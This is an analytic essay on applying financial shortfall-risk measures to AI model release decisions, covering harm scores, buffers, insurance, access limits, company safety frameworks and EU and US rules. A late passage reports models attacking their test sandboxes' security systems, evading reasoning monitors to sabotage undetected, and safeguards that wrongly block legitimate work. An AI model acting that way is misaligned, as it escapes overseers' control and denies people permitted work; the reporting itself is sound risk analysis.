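An answer that scores 0.5 for bias and zero for everything else has a combined score, H, of 0.5. An answer that also scores 0.5 for fairness has a combined score of 0.75. This is called a union of failures because any one failure raises the combined score. Many bad answers have scores close to 1, so Abhishek and colleagues convert H to −ln(1 − H), which spreads those scores out. The two answers then score 0.69 and 1.39, and each converted score is the sum of the contributions from the four dimensions.

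The product treats the four failures as independent, which Abhishek and colleagues describe as a heuristic. This may count the same flaw twice. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an average score of 0.315 for bias and 0.316 for fairness, and the two averages are also close for the other models. If judges often mark an answer down on both dimensions for the same reason, the combined score overstates how much is wrong with the answer.

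The main result for each model is its average score on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901. This is expected shortfall, calculated over prompts instead of years.

| Model | Average over all prompts | Average over worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

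Abhishek and colleagues conclude that ordinary averages hide important differences in the worst answers, but their numbers give only limited support for this. The eleven models rank almost the same by ordinary average as by tail average, with only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changing places. The models also differ more in their ordinary averages, in relative terms. The highest ordinary average is about fourteen times the lowest, compared with five times for the tail average. The tail average still helps show what goes wrong in the worst cases. Bias contributes 44% of the tail score for Llama 3.3 70B, while epistemic reliability contributes the most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%.

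Differences between prompts explain 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for differences between models, so a different set of prompts could produce a different tail for the same model. The judges are another source of uncertainty, because two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models being tested. A model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer, which would make it useless for many legitimate tasks.

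Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores do not estimate real-world harm rates. A biased ranking costs someone a job only if an employer uses the model, the bias affects that person's ranking, the employer follows the ranking, and the person would otherwise have been likely to get the job. Suppose employers use a model for 10 million applications, bias lowers 2% of the rankings, employers follow half of those, and one in ten of the people affected would have been hired without the bias. That would produce 10,000 wrongful refusals, the expected number in the three-harm example. SHARP cannot supply any of these four numbers. Even the 2% is unavailable, because its scores measure how severe the answers to selected prompts are, not how often rankings are biased in ordinary use.

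To estimate a distribution, a developer also needs to know whether the errors have a common cause. If the refusals were independent, the actual number would nearly always be within a few hundred of 10,000, and the tail would hardly matter. The example has a 20% chance of 50,000 refusals because one flaw could affect many employers at once. To estimate that chance, a developer would need results from many models or hiring systems, including how often pre-release testing missed a serious flaw.

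Hiring decisions, unlike biological attacks, happen in large numbers every day, so auditors could study them without waiting for a catastrophe. An auditor could submit matched applications that differ only in a characteristic such as the applicant's apparent sex, and compare the results. Employers' records could show how often they follow the model's ranking. This would be new work, because SHARP evaluates each answer separately and does not measure differences between groups of applicants, but it could use existing methods.

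### Which harm has a usable tail

None of the three harms yet has a distribution good enough to calculate shortfall risk with confidence. Cyber harm comes closest, because there are many past attacks and good records of some of the losses. This data can be used to estimate ordinary annual damage, but it is much less useful for estimating damage in extreme years.

For example, suppose the added cyber harm is $13.6bn with probability 10%, $67.9bn with probability 80% and $135.8bn with probability 10%. The amounts come from the range for the baseline, and the probabilities are illustrative. The expected harm is $69bn, and the required buffer at γ = 0.05 is $95bn. A lognormal distribution, which is often used for losses because it allows a few very large ones, could have the same 90% interval. But its tail, like that of a Pareto distribution, is so heavy that no finite buffer is enough. The published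 interval does not determine which distribution is right.

The most important losses may also be those with the least evidence. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds 0.00024 successful attacks on a whole country per year, each costing $10bn. This adds only $2.4m to expected harm, which rounds to zero in their table. If each attack cost $200bn instead, it would add $48m, still less than a thousandth of the $67.9bn total. But at γ = 0.05, that one type of attack would require a buffer of $37bn. An analyst can therefore reasonably ignore such attacks when estimating expected harm, but not when calculating shortfall risk.

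Once auditors collect data from real use, they could estimate the distribution of fairness harm better than that of cyber or biological harm. But wrongful refusals contribute so little to the total buffer that the data would be more useful for setting a separate limit on them.

The biological attack accounts for most of the buffer but has the weakest evidence, and averaging expert opinions does not fix this. Suppose half the experts put its annual probability at 0.01%, which would require a buffer of $2.1bn, and half put it at 1%. The average is then about 0.5%, which would require a buffer of $37bn. The higher estimates determine nearly all of this result, so a developer could change the release decision by choosing which experts to ask.

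## What could serve as the buffer for an AI model

A bank's losses are in money, so a dollar of cash covers a dollar of loss. An AI developer could also hold money, as reserves, insurance or a guarantee. Alternatively, it could limit access to the model, or leave a margin between its estimate of the risk and the most it will accept. Of these options, only money behaves like the buffer in the formula, though imperfectly.

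### Reserves and insurance

At γ = 0.05, the example with three harms required $15.4bn. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20bn for one company, and asks whether AI developers could pay that much in damages themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups, including those that have grown enormously since 2025, are in a weaker position because their main assets are software, reputation and staff, which may be worth little to creditors if the company fails.

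Existing insurance would contribute little after a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. For smaller losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many policies cover AI only because their wording doesn't mention it, and that insurers are now adding exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to reverse this trend. AI is difficult to insure partly because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from many customers at once.

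Trout and Koyejo's group thinks that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, they suggest combining private insurance with a government guarantee, as the Price-Anderson Act does for US nuclear power. Under that Act, traditional insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13bn more, and the government covers the rest. The two private layers total about $13.5bn, slightly less than the example requires.

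An insurance policy also reduces the measured risk less than a reserve of the same size. In a year without losses, the developer still has its reserve, so the exponential function gives a severity below 1. A policy pays nothing in that year, so the severity is 1. With an acceptance level of 1, the release would pass only if the policy covered the largest possible loss, $145.5bn. With an acceptance level of 1.1, the developer would need either a reserve of $13.5bn or a policy with a limit of $48.3bn, which is far above Trout's $20bn ceiling.

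Insurance can also affect how much harm occurs. A developer that no longer bears its losses has less reason to prevent them, but an insurer can demand safeguards and charge more for risky behaviour. Trout expects the second effect to be strongest for catastrophes that harm outsiders, and recommends compulsory insurance for those risks alone. Trout would prefer the insurer to be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone controls. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that a mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. These activities may justify compulsory insurance better than the payouts do, but a developer should not assume that the insurer will reduce the risk.

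### Who receives the money

Some insurance compensates the developer for its own losses but pays the public nothing. Liability insurance pays outsiders, but usually only if the developer is legally responsible. After a biological attack, victims might have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that it made a difference to the attack. Trout favours strict liability for certain catastrophes. Victims would then not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to connect the harm to the model.

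The sum may also be much too small to compensate the victims. A $15.4bn buffer is enough for the release to pass, but it is only 11% of the $140bn loss that the example assigns to a biological attack. If the whole buffer went to the families of the 10,000 dead, they would receive about $1.5m per death, compared with the $14m used to calculate the loss. Shortfall risk measures the amount needed to make the risk acceptable in advance. Because the attack is improbable, that amount can be too small to compensate everyone afterwards.

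Indirect losses can be larger than the direct damage. Trout, Koyejo and their coauthors report that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including $56bn for lost lives and property. They attribute most of the loss to fear. Insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which added to the loss by grounding aircraft and stopping construction. A developer that prices only deaths and damaged property would therefore underestimate the loss.

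Money works best as a buffer for cyber losses, since it can pay for repairs and lost business, but it can't make up for deaths. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay. Trout suggests a government could still charge premiums for such risks, but they would work as a tax that discourages risk-taking. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue, in the context of robots, that a low probability doesn't make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. They also ask who bears the risk and who can obtain redress, which the total loss doesn't show.

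### Buffers that may fail when needed

The standard formula assumes that $1bn set aside is worth $1bn in every scenario. Farkas, Koch-Medina and Munari (2013), in *Beyond cash-additive risk measures*, drop this assumption. They let a company invest its buffer in an asset that costs S0 today and pays an uncertain amount S at the end of the period. The required buffer is the smallest m that makes

X + (m/S0) × S

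acceptable, where X is the value of the company's position. If the asset always pays at least some fixed positive amount, the company can measure everything in units of that asset instead of dollars, and the usual theory applies. This conversion means dividing by S, so it fails if the asset can pay nothing. Farkas and colleagues were mainly concerned with bonds whose issuers may default. If no amount of the asset is enough, the required buffer is infinite, and they conclude that the asset is not an effective way to make that position acceptable.

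An AI developer's own assets could have the same problem. Suppose its buffer consists of investments that keep their full value in ordinary years but lose value after a biological attack. The table shows how much the developer would need for that harm alone at γ = 0.05.

| Value kept after an attack | Required buffer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $14.8bn |
| 50% | $20.9bn |
| 10% | $43.1bn |
| 0% | No amount is enough |

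A mutual insurer could be vulnerable in this way. A catastrophe caused by one model could damage the whole industry's reputation and finances, so the other members might have to pay when they were least able to. Catastrophe bonds are closer to cash, because investors put up the full sum in advance and a trust holds it until the bond matures or a defined catastrophe occurs. But funding them this way is expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. They also pay only if the event meets the definition in the contract.

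With the exponential function, a release can pass even if its buffer would be worthless after an attack and the people harmed would receive nothing. At γ = 0.04, $7.9bn of such assets would be enough, because the credit for unused money in ordinary years outweighs the severity of an attack. A regulator that accepts assets other than cash should therefore use a loss function that gives no credit for unused buffer, or count only money that would still be available after a catastrophe.

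### Limiting exposure

The developer can instead make harm less likely or less severe by restricting who can use the model and what they can do with it. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplier on the harm expected from public access. For each type of attack, they calculate it as

access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is the extent to which attackers can reach the model, and capability is how much of its ability they can use. Throughput is how much they can do with it, and detection failure is how much of the misuse goes unnoticed. Leakage covers routes around the safeguards, such as theft of the weights. If 10% of attackers get access, limits on use halve what they can do, and monitoring misses 30% of the misuse, the multiplier is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.5%. This assumes that attackers can use the model's full ability and that there is no leakage.

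The next table shows their multipliers for the least and most sophisticated attackers, and the resulting cyber harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Release condition | Least sophisticated | Most sophisticated | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8bn |
| Public access | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3bn |
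| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.090 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

To bring the added harm under $1bn a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of public access ($1bn/$67.9bn). To bring it under $500m, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 0.7%. Both percentages depend on the estimate of worldwide cybercrime. Over that estimate's 90% interval, the exposure allowed under the $1bn limit ranges from 0.7% to 7.4%.

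Anterola and colleagues take the $1bn figure from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. They compare it with a year's total damage from many attacks, most of them small, so a model could exceed it without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe. The figure may become more important in federal policy, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft Anthropic proposal also uses $1bn in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

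They call the 1.5% an audit target because it is the reduction that safeguards would have to achieve, not one that existing safeguards have been shown to achieve. Their estimate for vetted users, about 0.5% of the harm from public access, would meet the target. But they chose the multipliers themselves, without measurements or sources. To check a real system, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring or refusals, how often they take over legitimate accounts, and how well the developer protects the weights. Some of this data may not be public.

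Leakage alone could use up the whole allowance. If a thief published the weights, giving the same exposure as an open release, then with a multiplier of 2, an annual theft probability of 0.74% would add 1.5% to expected exposure. Vetting users more strictly would not reduce this part of the risk.

The average multiplier can also be badly misleading about extreme losses. Vetting excludes nearly all unskilled attackers but is less effective against states, whose agents can pose as legitimate users. The hypothetical $200bn attack on a whole country from the previous section required a buffer of $37bn under public access. With the multiplier of 0.090 for the most sophisticated attackers, it would still require $7.8bn. If the developer used the average multiplier of 0.005, it would calculate a buffer of only $0.5bn.

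### What safeguards do to the formula

Because of translation invariance, every extra dollar of cash lowers the remaining requirement by a dollar. A safeguard changes the probabilities or sizes of the losses, so its dollar value isn't fixed. For the biological attack at γ = 0.05, halving the probability lowers the required buffer by $6.1bn, from $14.8bn to $8.7bn. Removing the other half would save the remaining $8.7bn.

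A developer cannot calculate the new buffer from the multiplier and the original requirement alone. Suppose a safeguard cuts expected deaths by 90%. The required buffer is $2.1bn if the safeguard does this by making the attack less likely, but only about $20m if it does so by reducing the number of deaths in an attack. The developer therefore has to estimate a new distribution for each set of safeguards and recalculate the buffer.

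It can still work backwards to find how strong a safeguard must be. With $5bn in cash and the other harms unchanged, the developer in the example would pass if it cut the probability of the biological attack to 23% of its original level. But safeguards could not replace money entirely, because with an acceptance level of 1, any model that might cause harm needs some buffer, however small the risk. A regulator that wanted to accept safeguards alone would have to set a higher level. An acceptance level of 1.1 has the same effect as giving every developer an allowance of $1.9bn.

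### The safety margin in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks, including the overall risk, to be acceptable. They must include a safety margin in this judgement and describe the margin in a report to the AI Office.

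The margin must allow for changes and uncertainty in the sources of risk, the accuracy of the assessment, and the effectiveness of safeguards. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, or someone may circumvent or disable the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number or formula.

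If a developer defines its limit by a test score, the margin could be a number of points below that limit. Unlike a fixed amount of cash, a fixed number of points could have very different effects on harm at different scores. A developer that uses risk estimates can instead apply the margin to the probabilities. The next table does this for the biological attack at γ = 0.05, starting from safeguards that are expected to reduce its annual probability from 0.1% to 0.01%. The adjustments are invented, and each row includes the adjustments above it.

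| Adjustment | Annual probability | Required buffer |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.01% | $2.1bn |
| Later improvements double the probability | 0.02% | $4.0bn |
| The assessment is too low by a factor of three | 0.06% | $10.1bn |
| The safeguards have a 10% chance of failing completely | 0.114% | $16.2bn |

With all three adjustments, the required buffer is higher than the $14.8bn for a release without safeguards or a margin. This shows why the EU margin is not really a substitute for the buffer. It makes the requirement stricter, whereas money and safeguards help a developer meet it. The margin can prevent an overconfident estimate from leading to a release, but it doesn't compensate anyone or stop an attack.

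### A release rule

These pieces can be combined into one rule. The rule is a transfer from finance, not one that any of these sources propose. For a release plan a, let L_a be the total loss under that plan, including its safeguards and the safety margin. Let B_a be the money available in each scenario to pay the people harmed. The developer may release the model under plan a only if

E[ℓ(L_a − B_a)] ≤ x0

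Both L_a and B_a can vary between scenarios, so the condition can account for safeguards that fail, insurance that excludes certain events and investments that lose their value in a catastrophe. If the buffer is ordinary cash, B_a is the same in every scenario and the condition reduces to the original one.

To apply the rule, a regulator would first choose the loss function, the acceptance level and the kinds of money that count. The developer would describe who gets access and which safeguards apply, and independent auditors would measure how well those safeguards work. The developer would then add the safety margin, estimate the distribution of losses and test the condition. If the plan failed the test, the developer would revise it and test again.

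The result would hold only for the plan the developer tested. Wider access, a new tool or a successful jailbreak would require another calculation. Under the Code, developers must similarly update their reports if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

Suppose the developer in the example has $5bn in cash and the safeguards from the last table. Without a margin, it needs $2.1bn for the biological attack and about $0.6bn for the other two harms, so the plan passes. With the margin, it needs $16.8bn in total and the plan fails. For the plan to pass with $5bn, the safeguards would have to reduce the probability of an attack to less than 4% of its level without them. But a 10% chance that the safeguards fail completely keeps the probability at 10% or more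 of that level, however well they work otherwise. The developer would have to make complete failure less likely, for example by adding a second safeguard that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, or find at least another $5.7bn.

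## How release rules now treat several harms

AI developers assess dangers one at a time when deciding whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists thresholds for specific capabilities as the first element they share. In an April 2026 review of every stage of AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to accept or reject each risk separately under their frameworks. Methods for adding up the risks and criteria for judging the total were "often absent or left implicit".

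### Which dangers have thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers:

- Known chemical or biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use them.
- New chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.
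- Sabotage: people rely on the model so heavily, and it is so capable, that it could plausibly sabotage their work and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

These are capability thresholds, although the one for sabotage also depends on how people use the model. None of them limits how probable a catastrophe may be.

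Cyberattacks are not on the list, even though Anthropic restricts the cyber abilities of its newest public model. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate framework published to comply with California's SB 53. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with them.

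OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the three-harm example, the biological attack with 10,000 deaths would meet this definition, but the $5bn cyber loss and the 50,000 wrongful job refusals would not.

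Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. If a model reaches a level, the company reviews the case that the safeguards are adequate before releasing the model widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that DeepMind identifies these levels through "ongoing analysis" but leaves the details out of the framework.

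At all three companies, crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards rather than a ban on release. Meta's framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarised it in November 2025, is stricter in form. Under it, Meta does not release a model that gives attackers significant help, and it stops development at the next level up.

Anthropic has also weakened the link between its thresholds and its decisions. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has set out what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but it says it can't commit to doing this alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes this change as more honest than keeping commitments that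 a company would not follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own.

### How Anthropic judges the total

Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to judging all its risks together. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Each report must assess every threat, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not state how to combine the separate assessments into the overall one. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

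In the February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. Because each risk was low, the company concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

Several low risks can still add up to more than the public would accept. They also overlap, since sabotage is on the list partly because it could make other catastrophes more likely. In an example from a footnote in the February report, if sabotage made another catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the other catastrophe. An overall estimate would need many such calculations, with real probabilities.

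In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) describes the Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the ratings are given in words rather than numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the August edition raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that these terms have no strict definition. An outsider therefore can't tell how much more likely a catastrophe had become, or what rating would have stopped a release.

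According to Mowshowitz, the August report does give some numbers for new biological weapons. Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. With ten such groups, these ranges give a probability between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates Mowshowitz quotes. He considers even the highest estimate too low.

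Anthropic also wrote that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the expected damage is $200bn, the event would cost $20 trillion. The next table applies shortfall risk to a loss of that size.

| Probability per decade | Expected loss per year | Buffer at γ = 0.05 | Buffer at γ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $0.1bn | $19.76tn | $0.2tn |
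| 1 in 50 | $40bn | $19.88tn | $7.6tn |

At γ = 0.05, a 400-fold difference in probability changes the required buffer by less than 1%. The criterion would therefore effectively ban any release that contributed even slightly to such a catastrophe. At γ = 0.0005, the probability affects the buffer again, but the criterion treats losses of a few billion dollars almost exactly in proportion to their size. A regulator would struggle to find one exponential function that suits both a $5bn cyber loss and a $20tn pandemic.

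### Harm that several developers could cause

The harm profile in the example counts only harm that would not have happened without the release. Anthropic calls this marginal risk, and its Risk Reports also assess the risk that would exist if all developers had similar models and practices.

Suppose five developers offer equivalent models, and the annual probability of the biological attack is 0.1% higher as long as at least one of these models is available. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so each developer could correctly report a marginal risk of zero and hold no buffer for biological harm. The five models together would require a buffer of $14.8bn at γ = 0.05. A regulator that wanted to use shortfall risk would have to apply it to the group or assign each developer a share of the harm.

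Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is an important part of the case for going ahead, Anthropic must explain how its models compare with its competitors' models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. But these requirements are procedural and set no limit on the combined risk.

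A release criterion would also miss some of the risk from models that a developer does not release. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is specialised for internal tasks or too dangerous to release. Keeping it internal prevents public misuse, but the model could still sabotage Anthropic's own research.

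### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for GPT-6 Astra, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

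OpenAI based its conclusion on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

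OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards against both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards had improved. Whether the safeguards were sufficient depends on how much risk remained and how much OpenAI was willing to accept, and the announcement gives no number for either. A shortfall-risk criterion would have required OpenAI to specify both, as a loss distribution and an acceptance level. OpenAI could have reached the same decision, but outsiders could then have challenged its assumptions.

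According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A criterion that counts only harm from misuse would ignore these disruptions and could favour safeguards that make the model much less useful.

Judging each harm separately can also hide a weakness that several of them share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate restrictions. But a failure of this monitoring would be a shared cause of several harms, so an assessment that treats each harm separately would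 have to include the failure in every category it affects.

### Fairness has tests but no threshold

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for fairness. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

OpenAI tests many kinds of behaviour that its Preparedness Framework does not cover. The Astra system card reports how the model responds to conversations about self-harm, to users under 18 and to harmful requests that combine text and images. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests with images, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing a model with its predecessor does not show whether it is good enough to release. A model that refuses hateful requests may still rank job applicants unfairly.

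The threshold is missing partly because discrimination is hard to express as a risk estimate. Ziosi and colleagues think this is true even when the estimate is in words. But a company could set a limit on the differences that an audit with matched applications finds, without estimating how many people lose a job as a result.

European law covers some of this harm by regulating the hiring system instead of the underlying model. The EU's AI Act treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" of such a system be acceptable. The company that sells the hiring system must make this judgement, and it may not have developed the model. In that case, the developer assesses cyber and biological harm, the seller assesses unfair hiring, and neither has to combine the results.

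### Setting capability thresholds from a risk limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from the amount of risk society will accept. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk, then models how a capability could lead to harm and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, paired with safeguards that would keep the risk below the limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

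Other industries have explicit risk limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found no comparably clear limits at AI companies.

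An invented example shows how their method would work for biological weapons. Suppose a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a successful attack. Suppose also that there is one attempt every ten years on average, and that an attempt without AI has a 1% chance of success. The capability threshold would then be a 2% chance of success with the model's help, because 0.1 × (2% − 1%) = 0.1%. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from using the model, the threshold would rise to 11% for those who could still use it.

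The method still relies on uncertain estimates. If there were three attempts every ten years instead of one, a model without safeguards could raise the chance of success only to 1.33%. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. The method does let experts debate the estimates before a particular release is at stake.

If the limit applied to the total risk, the thresholds would also depend on each other. Suppose the developer in the three-harm example has exactly the $15.4bn it needs at γ = 0.05, and the next model requires $1bn more for cyber harm. The developer would have to lower the probability of the biological attack from 0.1% to 0.091% to stay within its buffer. In the three companies' frameworks, by contrast, a model's cyber capability does not affect the biological threshold.

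### Overall risk in the EU Code

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice goes further than the companies' frameworks because it requires "the overall systemic risk" to be acceptable, as well as each individual risk. Under the Code, developers define tiers for individual risks based mainly on what the model can do, but the Code gives no method for judging the overall risk.

The choice of method could change the result. Under the Code, developers must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% annual chance of catastrophe from each, and the four are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 3.9%. The developer could call the overall risk acceptable because each part is acceptable, while a regulator who wanted the total below 2% would disagree,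 and the Code does not settle which of them is right.

Developers may not have numbers to combine. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code lets developers express a risk as a probability distribution, a range of probabilities and losses in euros, or a word such as "moderate". A developer that estimates cyber losses in euros and rates manipulation as "moderate" cannot add the two. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that combining risks loses information and that the risks may affect one another. They found little research on whether older methods of combining risks, such as a weighted sum, work for frontier AI.

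The requirement is still useful because it makes developers defend an overall judgement instead of leaving it implicit. Shortfall risk would be one way to make that judgement precise, although nothing in the Code suggests it.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. These thresholds determine which risks a developer must address, but neither law sets a maximum probability for such an incident.

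If 50 casualties and $1bn are equally serious, each casualty is equivalent to $20m. The laws don't make this conversion, and it would be strange, because a serious injury would count as much as a death. At the $14m per death used in the three-harm example, 50 deaths would be valued at $0.7bn.

The definition never adds casualties and damage together, so an incident with 49 deaths and $0.99bn of damage does not count as a catastrophe. If each death is valued at $20m, that incident costs $1.97bn, nearly twice the cost at which deaths alone or damage alone would count. If each death is valued at $14m, it costs $1.68bn, but an incident with 51 deaths and no damage, which costs $0.71bn, does count.

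| Incident | Cost at $14m per death | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths, no damage | $0.71bn | Yes |
| 49 deaths, $0.99bn of damage | $1.68bn | No |
| No deaths, $1.01bn of damage | $1.01bn | Yes |

This gap matters most for attacks that cause both kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack that damages a power grid and leaves hospitals without electricity. A rule that counted each casualty as $20m and applied a single $1bn limit would close the gap. Legislators would have to defend putting a dollar value on a life, which they can avoid under the present wording.

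Like value at risk, the definition ignores how far an incident exceeds the limit, so 51 serious injuries and a million deaths fall into the same category. That is reasonable for deciding which risks a developer must report on, but not for deciding whether to release a model.

California's definition also covers harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack in which criminals direct the model at each step would therefore fall outside the definition, even if it caused $5bn of damage. Unfair hiring on any scale would also fall outside it, because wrongly rejecting an applicant causes neither physical injury nor damage to property.

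## Whether one monetary score can represent different harms

California and New York avoid putting a price on a life by setting separate limits for casualties and damage, although their figures imply $20m per casualty. Shortfall risk applied to a total loss doesn't allow separate limits. The three-harm example needed prices for a death ($14m) and a wrongful job refusal ($10,000), and the required buffer is very sensitive to both prices.

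### The case for stating prices

Anyone who chooses consistently between money and safety has an exchange rate between them, even if they never state it. Suppose a developer pays $50m for a safeguard that prevents five expected deaths, but declines to pay $60m for another that would prevent three. If the developer cares only about money and deaths, it values preventing one expected death at between $10m and $20m.

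Choices that fit no single exchange rate between money and lives can prevent fewer deaths than the same money could have prevented. Suppose another developer spends $30m to prevent one expected death from cyberattacks but refuses to spend $5m to prevent one from biological attacks. If it could spend the $30m on biological safeguards at $5m per death, it would prevent six expected deaths instead of one.

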